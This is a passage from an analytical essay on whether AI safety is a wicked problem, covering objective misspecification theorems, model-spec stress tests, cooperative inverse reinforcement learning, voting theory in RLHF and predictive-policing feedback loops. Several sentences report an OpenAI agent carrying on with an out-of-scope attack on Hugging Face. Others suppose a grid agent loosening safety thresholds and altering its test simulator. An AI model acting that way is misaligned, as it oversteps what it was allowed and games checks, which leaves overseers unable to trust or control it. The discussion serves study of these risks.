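| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 6.93 | 4.39 |
| 6, 3, 2, 1 | 6.60 | 3.58 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 6.00 | 2.20 |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 6.00 | no lower limit |

The official could put nine million into schools and only one million into each of the other services, and still do no worse than the system.

The last column replaces the square root with the logarithm, which suits goods that nobody can do without. The total is about −0.45 if drains still receive £10,000, and about −5.05 if they receive £100. It falls without limit as spending on drains approaches zero, and no amount of extra schooling makes up for the loss.

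Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. A robot receives a score that depends on only some of them and pushes that score as high as it can. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the outcome can become worse than any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer included. The result requires these conditions:

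- Resources are limited, so that beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of value, the set of possible states at least that good is compact.)
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The score never changes, and the robot optimises it fully.

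The proof starts from the highest-scoring state among those that meet some minimum the person would accept. From there, the robot can still raise the score by taking a little from an attribute the score omits and using it to increase one it includes. The new state has a higher score than any acceptable state, so it can't be acceptable. A robot that keeps raising its score must therefore leave the acceptable states.

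This result applies to the logarithmic town but not to the square-root town, because spending on drains cannot fall below zero and a square-root town without drains has lost only a limited amount. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the score includes only two of these, whichever two they are, total value rises for a while and then falls below its starting point.

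Relaxing the conditions in either of two ways changes the outcome. The first is to have the robot leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that each gain in score is a real gain. In the town that spends 6, 3, 2 and 1 million, a system that kept drains at one million and divided the rest equally among the other three would raise the total from 6.60 to 6.74. But its designers would have to make it leave alone things they never listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult. The second is to keep updating the score, which works if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not hinder the updates.

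Designers might hope to avoid the problem by specifying much more. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, estimate how much more a very capable system would need. They consider a fixed objective that scores outcomes, such as the number of power cuts on an electricity grid. An agent with that objective might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that tests its code. Designers can rule out any such trick once they have noticed it, but there are too many to list beforehand. The main theorem puts a lower limit on the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

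bits required ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out an acceptable outcome. Dividing by p matters because most acceptable outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to cover many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that there might be millions or billions of alternatives.

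The size of that figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the agent must achieve 0.5 on average, an agent with a random objective would average 0.001, and p is one in a million. The formula then requires about four million bits, roughly the text of a novel. The figure becomes astronomical only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare and learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about most others. Human values are more regular than that, since anyone who knows that a blackout in March is bad knows that one in April would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues offer a version in which similar outcomes share a value, and argue that the requirement stays large, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. They also prove that an agent with limited capabilities can use a modest objective to do better than the starting point. The theorem therefore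 gives much more reason to worry about strong optimisation of a fixed score than about incomplete specifications in general.

### Contradictions and gaps in published specifications

Developers of language models write their specifications in ordinary language, which can refer to honesty or kindness without listing every outcome. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in thirty minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

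Zhang and colleagues put the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. Of some 300,000 scenarios, more than 220,000 produced a significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult, and the companies train their models on different documents, so these figures do not measure defects in any single document.

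A better test checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. Three language models, one of them also among the five tested, judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. If five very different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed. All five failed, or were too ambiguous to pass, in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed least and 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. So even in the hardest group, the judges found at least one answer that the specification allowed in about nine scenarios out of ten.

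Some failures came from conflicts between principles. The Model Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions and also to avoid giving dangerous help. When information could be used for either research or harm, a model would break one of these rules whether it answered or refused. Other cases exposed gaps in the spec. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items. Some then offered useful safety advice and others offered nothing, but the judges rated all the responses equally compliant.

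The judges also often disagreed with one another. Any two of them gave the same verdict between 68 and 77 per cent of the time. For example, two judges given the same specification differed over a home-schooling science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. OpenAI's o3 found no falsehood in it, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the omission itself broke the requirement to be factual.

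Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models strongly predicts faults in the specification, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) repeats that conclusion in its review of such tests. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) objects that this evidence is indirect. Models may disagree because their training or abilities differ, and outsiders don't know which version of the specification shaped which model. Models may also resolve a real contradiction in the same way, so that no disagreement appears.

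Xie and colleagues divided the OpenAI Model Spec into 405 rules, each with when it applies and what behaviour it requires, and grouped related rules. They then used a language model to search for contradictions between rules of equal authority, since the document already settles conflicts between rules of different authority. To report a contradiction, the model had to describe a possible situation in which both rules applied, no behaviour could satisfy both, and none of the document's examples or exceptions resolved the conflict.

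The search produced 13 candidates, and Xie and colleagues confirmed five by hand. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule forbids changes the user didn't request, and another requires code to run. OpenAI's developers responded positively to the report and began discussing the five cases.

Five contradictions among 405 rules is few, although the search did not compare every pair and may have missed some. An editor could probably fix all five easily. Vagueness is harder to remove, because every clarification uses words that someone must interpret, even when the aim is narrow. Großmann gives the example of researchers who tried to remove gender stereotypes from the word associations a program had learned. They removed the link between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". An instruction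 to remove all gendered associations would have been clearer but wrong, because a queen is female by definition.

### Learning a target instead of stating it

Since any list of values may leave something out, a designer can instead build a system that treats its target as unknown and tries to learn it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) formalizes this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on. This gives the robot a reason to watch and the human a reason to teach. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that only learns from a human working alone does worse than the two could do together. For example, a person making coffee alone makes only the cup she wants, but if she were teaching a robot, she might also show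 it which other cups she would accept.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster way to solve such games and drops the earlier assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the human taught the robot and the robot interpreted her behaviour as teaching, which gave her more of what she wanted.

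The town's budget shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose value is logarithmic and the system assigns only a one in ten chance that drains matter. To maximise expected value, it spends about £390,000 on drains and £3.87 million on each of the other services. If drains do matter, the total value is 3.11, which is less than the 4.39 from an equal split but far better than an unlimited loss. The system can also improve the plan as it learns more.

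This works only if the system initially gives some probability to the possibility that drains matter, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Its designers no longer have to say which things matter, but they have to supply a range of possibilities wide enough to include the truth. They also have to supply some account of how behaviour reflects wants, because the student's record of late essays fits several motives. The basic game also assumes that the human already knows her own reward function, whereas people often discover what they want only when they see the result. A learned target therefore still depends on a specification, though a mistake in it may be easier to correct.

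Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences are a limited representation of human values, so a system could learn someone's preferences perfectly and still miss much of what that person cares about. A record that the student chose a ghost-written ending over an unfinished essay does not include her reasons. She may have been ashamed of a choice that another student might make without a second thought.

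One alternative is to write down the norms of a role. For example, a tutor may explain and encourage but may not write a pupil's essay, and applying that rule doesn't require knowing all of the pupil's preferences. A rule that applies directly to the tutor's actions also falls outside Marklund and colleagues' theorem, which is about objectives that score outcomes. But the Model Spec consists largely of norms for an assistant's role, and the stress tests found gaps and conflicts in them. Norms may be a better basis for a specification than preferences, and safer to give a strong optimiser, but they may be no more complete.

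### Whether language models have already solved the problem

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made specification much easier than many people expected. Earlier writers on AI risk worried about machines that follow a wish too literally. In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, someone wishes his mother were far from the centre of a burning building. The wish doesn't mention her health, so a genie could grant it by throwing her out. Nate Soares, also of the institute, used the story of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods.

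GPT-4 rarely made that kind of mistake. Barnett observed that it generally followed what he meant and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. His main claim is that people can ask such a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. This is more specific than claiming that the model understands human values, since a system could understand them and lie about them. On his view, developers could use the model as a specification that nobody had to write, and the complexity of human values shows only that machines have to learn them from data.

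According to Barnett, the standard reply from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger is that the hard part was always getting a system to care about human values, not getting it to understand them. Barnett agrees that this problem remains. But he quotes Soares's 2016 statement that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task", and concludes that the institute had expected both problems to be hard. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he adds that GPT-4 might only be pretending to be ethical, but that the simpler explanation is that its training generalised well. He accepts that this does not show that systems smarter than people will be easy to align.

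The OpenAI agent recognised that the Hugging Face attack was out of scope but carried on, a clear case of knowing what is wanted without being motivated to do it. This supports the reply as a point about technical alignment, but it also supports Barnett on specification, since a better description of the target would not have helped.

Barnett's proposal is weaker where a system optimises hard against the model's judgment. An evaluator can be right about almost every ordinary outcome and wrong about a few strange ones. A powerful optimiser searches for the highest rating, so it will tend to find outcomes that the evaluator rates too highly. This also happens when a chatbot's reward score keeps rising after its answers have started to get worse. Barnett replies that it is unreasonable to demand better judgment than a human's, and that Yudkowsky did not demand this in his essay. That is a good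 answer in the dispute about what people used to believe, but a person's judgment may also fail if a machine searches millions of options for the one most likely to fool them.

### Complete and adequate specifications

As worded, the premise is that following any specification will sometimes lead away from what the developers were aiming at. This is very likely true for a broad target such as one person's good. Each of Gabriel's candidates fails in some situation or is hard to state, published specifications contain gaps, and a system that learns its target depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

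But an incomplete specification can be good enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). People who sign a contract can't foresee every contingency, so they often leave gaps and expect a court with better information to fill them later. Such contracts work well enough for commerce. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible" and want researchers to assume, when designing systems, that some divergence will remain.

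Whether a gap in the specification is tolerable depends on how hard the system optimises, how much damage the gap can cause and whether someone can fill it in time. If an assistant returns code with a syntax error because two rules conflict, the user loses a few minutes. If an agent running a power grid loosens the shutdown thresholds, it may cause a blackout before anyone reads the log. Adequate specifications exist for many narrow tasks, but nobody has one for a very capable system that maximises a fixed score for outcomes across the whole world. The theorems suggest that adding more items to the list may never produce one.

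The argument that AI safety is a wicked problem depends on the stronger claim that no adequate specification exists, but the evidence supports that claim only for systems of this extreme kind. Developers could instead build systems that optimise less hard, leave more things alone or ask before acting. These are definite engineering aims, though they may be difficult to meet.

Somebody also has to judge what counts as "adequate". The student can decide for herself whether her assistant's remaining mistakes are worth putting up with. But when the same assistant has millions of users, some may find mistakes intolerable that others would gladly accept.

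## Whether disagreement between people rules out a single target

If an assistant has millions of users, some will want a behaviour that others object to. The premise about disagreement is that no neutral procedure removes such conflicts. Separating disagreements about facts, values and who may decide helps to test this premise.

People may disagree about whether an AI assistant should give its opinion on abortion when asked. Some think it should keep quiet because its opinion would sway voters, while others doubt that it would change anyone's mind. An experiment could settle that factual dispute. People who agree about the effect may still disagree over values, such as whether influencing voters is worse than evading a direct question. They may also disagree about whether the company, the user or a national parliament should decide. For example, someone who wants a neutral assistant may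 still object to an American company making that choice for Brazilians.

Combining many people's judgments works well for factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point to a large literature on using voting to answer such questions. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) treats every disagreement as if it were about facts. Its reward model gives each answer one score, and when a person picks the lower-scoring answer, the choice is counted as noise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, object that such choices may reflect different values rather than errors, as when one user wants a candid assistant and others want a neutral one.

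### When majority preference runs in a circle

Suppose a developer is considering three policies for how its assistant handles political questions. The assistant could *decline* to discuss such questions, *survey* the main positions, or *answer* with the position it finds best supported. Its users fall into three equal groups.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
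| Cautious | decline | survey | answer |
| Curious | survey | answer | decline |
| Blunt | answer | decline | survey |

Cautious people want the assistant to avoid politics as far as possible. Curious people want information, preferably from all sides. Blunt people want a straight answer, and would rather get no answer than an overview that makes bad arguments look respectable.

Each person's ranking is consistent. But the cautious and the blunt prefer declining to surveying, the cautious and the curious prefer surveying to answering, and the curious and the blunt prefer answering to declining. The majority preferences therefore form a circle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. Whichever policy the developer adopts, two thirds of users would prefer one particular alternative.

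Holding the votes one after another doesn't help, because whoever sets the order can get any of the three results. If users first choose between declining and surveying, declining wins and then loses to answering. If they start with surveying and answering, surveying wins and then loses to declining. If they start with answering and declining, answering wins and then loses to surveying.

### What Arrow's theorem shows about AI

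In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. His theorem is about procedures that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. He imposed these conditions:

- The procedure works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group's ranking covers all the options and contains no circles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group's ranking puts A above B.
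- Whether the group's ranking puts A above B depends only on how individuals rank A against B, and not on what they think of some other option. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that the only procedures that meet all of these are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences become the group's, whatever anyone else wants.

According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is that a procedure has to relax independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Many sensible voting rules do this, but they can give different results from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 people rank three options.

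| | 4 people | 4 people | 9 people | 4 people | 2 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant-runoff voting eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The majority preferences form a circle, and a rule called ranked pairs drops the one with the smallest margin. B comes first under this rule because the dropped preference is A's one-vote win over B.

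Arrow's theorem shows that AI developers who have only people's rankings cannot combine them with a rule that meets all the theorem's conditions for every possible population. A similar theorem covers rules that pick a single winner, so the problem remains even if developers need only one policy instead of a full ranking. This supports the premise, because every usable rule fails some condition, and people who lose under one rule might have won under another.

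But the theorem doesn't show that circles are common. A real population may have a clear favourite, which many rules will pick. The theorem also doesn't show that every rule that relaxes a condition is unfair, and it doesn't address whether engineers can make a system follow a target once a vote has chosen one.

The theorem also does not cover procedures that use more information than rankings. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that two constraints behind it may not apply to AI systems: that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's, and that voters need a reason to be honest. Honesty is the subject of a related theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, and dishonesty remains a problem when people supply the data. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10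 and expects two others to give it 6. If she rates it honestly, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what she wants. Using the median would prevent this, since it is 6 either way, but the median also does not reflect how strongly she feels.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

A reward model gives each answer a score, so it always produces a ranking and cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give each answer any score, standard training would rank answers by the Borda count. This voting rule scores an answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative. It favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate.

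In the circle of three policies, each policy wins one contest with two thirds of the vote and loses another with one third, so its Borda score is one half. If the data contain every pair equally often, the reward model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split in contests that actually go two to one. Optimisation then favours none of the three, and the language model's behaviour does not change.

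Now suppose the data also include a paraphrase of the survey, which people like exactly as much as the original. Declining now beats two answers instead of one, and its Borda score against the other answers rises to 5/9. Answering loses to one more answer, and its score falls to 4/9. Training will favour declining, although no user's opinion has changed. Arrow's independence condition rules out this kind of dependence on other options. Near-duplicates are common because language models write the candidate answers and often repeat themselves. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but someone has to decide which answers count as close.

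Real reward models are less flexible, because they also have to score answers that nobody has compared. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They tested training against two standards. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everybody prefers A to B, the model ranks A above B. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires training to find a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair whenever the model can produce one.

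Ge and colleagues proved that standard training and a broad family of similar methods can fail both. Training can overrule a unanimous population, which is surprising because no standard voting rule does that. This happens because a single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and getting a unanimous comparison backwards may let the model fit many others better. A model that could score each answer separately would not make this mistake.

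Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both standards. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presented a training algorithm that violates these standards less often than the usual method does. The failures are therefore faults in particular methods, and engineers can reduce them. They are poor evidence that people's disagreement makes an acceptable target impossible.

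### How strongly people care

Neither a ranking nor a comparison between two answers records how much people care. Suppose 60 per cent of users value answer A at 0.1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value B at 1.0 and A at 0. A's average value is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and B's is 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model fits this result by scoring A about 0.41 higher than B, and training pushes the language model towards A, even though A's average value is much lower.

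Collecting more comparisons of this kind would not help, because the data would look the same if the majority cared intensely and the minority hardly at all. Slightly richer questions might help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out how preferences are distributed in the population. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

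But measuring how strongly people feel does not settle which answer to choose. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but anyone who cares about equality will prefer the first answer.

Hesitation can also reveal strength of feeling. Suppose the formula that reward models use also describes each user's own choices, so that a user picks A over B with probability

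1 / (1 + e^−β(value of A − value of B))

where a larger β means that users choose more consistently. With β at 5, a member of the 60 per cent picks A only about 62 per cent of the time, because the difference hardly matters to them. A member of the 40 per cent picks B more than 99 per cent of the time. B then wins about 62 per cent of all comparisons, so training favours the answer with the higher average.

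Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this model of choice, with values between 0 and 1, to calculate how much average value training can lose. They define a method's *distortion* as the best average value that any permitted model could achieve, divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what was possible. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

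(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. The proof uses a small minority with strong feelings. For example, suppose a fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining users value the special answer at 0 and all the others at 0.1. With β at 5, every comparison splits almost exactly evenly, so the data give no hint that any answer is special. Yet its average value is 0.20, and the others average 0.08.

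The bounds for particular methods depend on whether the trained model must stay close to the model it started from. For large β, they are roughly as follows.

| Method | Free to move | Must stay close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee, one comparison per user | β/2 | β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | at least β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β |

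If developers choose the comparison pairs in a correlated way, RLHF's distortion in the last column has no upper limit for a given β.

The exponential result comes from a case with one popular answer and two weak ones. One weak answer is worth a little to the large majority, and the other is worth a great deal to a tiny minority. Nearly all the comparisons set a weak answer against the popular one, and the minority's enthusiasm lets its favourite win slightly more of these. If the starting model almost never produces the popular answer, training can't move the model far enough to adopt it. RLHF then picks the minority's favourite, although the majority's weak answer has a far higher average value. Gölz and colleagues constructed such cases to find the worst possible outcome, so the cases don't show how much value an ordinary training run loses.

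Nash learning does better because it doesn't score answers. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat on average in direct comparisons. In the circle of three policies, the assistant would decline, survey or answer, each a third of the time. This treats the groups equally, but users might reasonably object that an assistant's political policy should not depend on chance.

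Even perfect knowledge of everyone's values might not be enough. Eckersley draws on proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about choices that affect how many people will live and how well. One proof starts with a small, very happy population. Making those people slightly happier and adding many others whose lives are barely worth living does not seem to make things worse. Sharing the welfare equally, so that everyone is a little above the level of the worst off, seems at least as good, and raising everyone slightly is better still. Each step looks reasonable, but together they imply that a huge population with very low welfare is better than the original one, a conclusion most people reject.

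Eckersley thinks this matters for systems that allocate scarce medical resources, among others. He proposes objectives that can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, and proves that escaping a circle of this kind requires at least two uncertain comparisons. If only one were uncertain, the other comparisons would determine it. A system with such an objective could ask for human supervision when it reached an unranked pair, though Eckersley admits that none of the ways of acting under this uncertainty is ideal. A partial ranking is still a specification, so his result counts against a complete ranking of outcomes more than against having a target.

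### How much people disagree about AI behaviour

These theorems show what can go wrong when people disagree, but not how often they do. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes in response to the disagreements. A second-hand summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports 80 per cent agreement and participants from more than 50 countries.

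In a follow-up post, OpenAI explains that the prompts covered principles on which people might plausibly differ, such as fairness and presenting views from across a spectrum of opinion. A high rate of agreement on such questions is evidence against the idea that people's values are irreconcilable. But a rate of 80 per cent could mean that everybody objects to a fifth of the cases, or that a fifth of the people object to nearly all of them. A developer could respond to scattered objections by editing the document, whereas a consistent minority might need its own assistant. The follow-up's ratings recorded whether a participant wanted a feature in an answer and, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much they cared. Such data can capture some of what simple comparisons miss.

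Low disagreement may also reflect how similar the available answers were. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that language models by default give similar answers to the same prompt, which makes it hard to learn what people with different tastes want. The researchers therefore generated more varied answers for their dataset, Community Alignment. At least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts, and 66 per cent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The researchers describe it as the first preference dataset in which several people annotate the same prompts. Having several annotators per prompt makes it possible to see whether people choose differently.

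Halpern and colleagues cite another dataset, PRISM, as evidence that ideas of correct behaviour vary with people's backgrounds and cultures. They also discuss Collective Constitutional AI, a project that used public input to write principles for a language model. Asking people for principles instead of comparisons still requires combining their views, because someone has to turn many proposals into one document and settle the conflicts between them.

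People who accept the same principles may also apply them differently. One annotator may prefer a medical answer that calms the patient, and another may prefer a complete one. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) measured how annotators in two public datasets implicitly ranked such principles, and argues that current methods give them too much discretion with too little scrutiny. So people who agree with a published document may agree less about what an assistant should do. The surveys suggest that people agree on a good deal but persistently disagree in particular areas.

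### Fair processes, voting rules and separate systems

Gabriel responds to moral disagreement by looking for fair principles that people with different beliefs can all endorse, instead of trying to identify the true ones. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling propose that AI systems follow principles that result from a fair process. Großmann objects that someone then has to define the fair process. The example of the 23 voters supports this objection, because supporters of A, B and C can each name a respectable voting rule under which their option wins. Anyone who can predict the result of each process has a reason to argue for the one that favors their option.

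People can still agree on a process despite this objection. They often accept a procedure before they know who it will favour, and keep to it after losing because they expect to win another time. A process can be fair enough to use even if it isn't strictly neutral. Such a process is hardest to accept for a group that expects to lose every time, such as a minority that cares intensely about something a majority mildly opposes.

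Conitzer and colleagues want developers to use voting theory as a design tool. In one proposal, a jury ranks the possible answers to each prompt, and an explicit rule combines the rankings before the reward model learns from them. In another, a model predicts how different kinds of people would rate each answer, and the developers combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample. Either method would make the rule visible so people could argue about it, whereas standard training applies something close to the Borda count without anyone having chosen it.

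But voting theory compares the advantages and drawbacks of different rules without establishing which one a society should want or who should get a vote. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether experienced evaluators should count for more than others, and note that small children and animals might need representatives. A better voting rule will not settle these disputes, because they are about who may decide.

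Another reply is to build several systems. If one assistant served the 60 per cent who prefer A and another served the 40 per cent who prefer B, the average value would be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.46, which is higher than with either answer alone. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a separate reward model for each group, or adapt one model to each user from a few of that user's preferences.

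Separate systems work well when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. They do not settle whether an assistant should help write misleading political messages, because those messages also affect the people who receive them. Personal assistants may also reinforce what their users already believe. Conitzer and colleagues add that a national government may need one system for all its citizens, and that systems with different goals may conflict. Someone also has to decide where to draw the lines between groups and what no group's assistant may do.

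People might agree more easily on that last point, since those who disagree about what an assistant should say on abortion may all want it to refuse to help build a biological weapon. A target of widely accepted prohibitions would leave the rest to users or to separate systems. This is probably the best answer to the premise when "AI safety" means preventing catastrophe. However, OpenAI's survey focused on contestable principles, so it is little help in measuring agreement on outright prohibitions.

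People can also agree on a prohibition and disagree about what it covers. Nearly everyone might accept that an assistant should not help people commit violence, and still disagree about the user in the stress tests who wanted a weapon for self-defence. Ge and colleagues also showed that training can reverse even a unanimous preference. Developers who want a firm prohibition would do better to state it separately than to rely on a reward model to learn it from comparisons.

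### The comparison with law and taxation

Societies make laws and collect taxes despite the same difficulties. Suppose three equal groups, A, B and C, must split a £90 million tax bill by majority vote. They start with £30 million each. A and B can vote to pay £20 million each and leave £50 million to C. C can then offer A a deal in which A pays £10 million, C pays £30 million and B pays £50 million. B can respond with its own offer, and the bargaining can go on for ever. Governments still write tax codes that collectors can follow.

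Developers can adopt a single target and revise it later even when people disagree about values, but the disagreement prevents them from showing that everyone ought to accept that target as the correct one. Disagreement about values makes AI no more intractable than many things governments already manage. Rittel and Webber would not find this comparison reassuring, since they counted even adjusting a tax rate as a wicked problem.

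The larger difference at present is who gets to decide. Voters can remove a legislature that sets an unpopular tax, and courts publish reasons for their judgments, which the losing side can challenge. Annotators interpret principles much as judges do, but they do not have to defend their interpretations in public. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI describes its specification as an evolving document with a process for changing it, and says it is investing in ways to collect public feedback. This resembles amending a law, except that the company decides which changes to accept and most people its models affect have no vote. Governments could reduce this difference by regulating assistants within their own borders, as they set their own taxes, or by giving the public a formal part in writing the specifications.

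## How deployed systems change the values they are judged by

People who agree on a target may want something else after a year of using the system built to meet it. The premise about deployment is that AI systems change their own target in this way, along with the rest of the problem. It covers three effects: a system may alter the data it later learns from, it may alter what people want, and a safety measure may alter the behaviour it was meant to measure.

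Drivers slow down near speed cameras, so the readings understate how fast people drive elsewhere. Models that recognise tests can likewise make test results less informative, as Großmann points out. This makes it harder for developers to tell whether a system meets its target, but it does not change the target.

### A police program that learns from its own patrols

Some police forces use software to predict where crime will happen, and send patrols there. The patrols discover crimes, and the software learns from the records of those crimes. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this process with an urn of coloured balls. A precinct has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds red balls for recorded crimes in A and black balls for recorded crimes in B. Each day has three steps:

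1. The software draws a ball at random and puts it back. A red ball sends the officer to A, and a black ball sends her to B.
2. The officer discovers a crime there with a probability equal to the district's true crime rate.
3. If she discovers one, the software adds a ball of that district's colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

The precinct wants each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. If the two crime rates are equal, each district should get half. Ensign and colleagues show that the software's long-run split is instead random, with probabilities that depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, a split close to 90–10 is as likely as one close to 50–50. If it held many more red balls, perhaps because officers used to patrol A more heavily, A will probably keep receiving most of the patrols.

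Now suppose the officer finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, so that B should get about 52 per cent of patrols. When half the balls are black, the next ball added is black with probability 11/21, or about 52.4 per cent. When 90 per cent are black, that probability is about 90.8 per cent. The probability of adding a black ball is always slightly higher than the share of black balls already in the urn, so that share gradually rises, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

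Ensign and colleagues also simulated two districts of Oakland, California. They filled the urn using past incident records and treated estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. The district with more crime should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but in the simulation it eventually received all of them.

Crimes that residents report reduce the error because they enter the records wherever the officer is. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the model's formula gives the busier Oakland district about 60 per cent of patrols, which is much closer to the correct share but still wrong. To remove the error, the software has to discard a percentage of each district's discovered crimes equal to that district's percentage of patrols. Over 1,000 days with 900 visits to A and 100 to B, the officer would discover about 90 crimes in A and 11 in B. The software would discard 90 per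 cent of A's records and 10 per cent of B's, keeping about 9 and 9.9, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11.

This repair assumes that discovered and reported crimes reflect the true rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might fail because real crime reports are often unreliable in ways that vary by area and type of crime. But the feedback in their model distorts only the evidence about crime and never changes the precinct's aim, so engineers can say exactly what the software got wrong. Residents may dispute that aim, but the feedback did not cause the dispute.

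### Rewards that depend on a changeable person

If a system changes people's preferences, engineers may no longer have a fixed aim to check it against. Carroll and colleagues describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model of a learning agent, the agent takes an action a in state s, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

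Different versions of the same person can therefore score the same action differently. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best under every θ the person could come to have.

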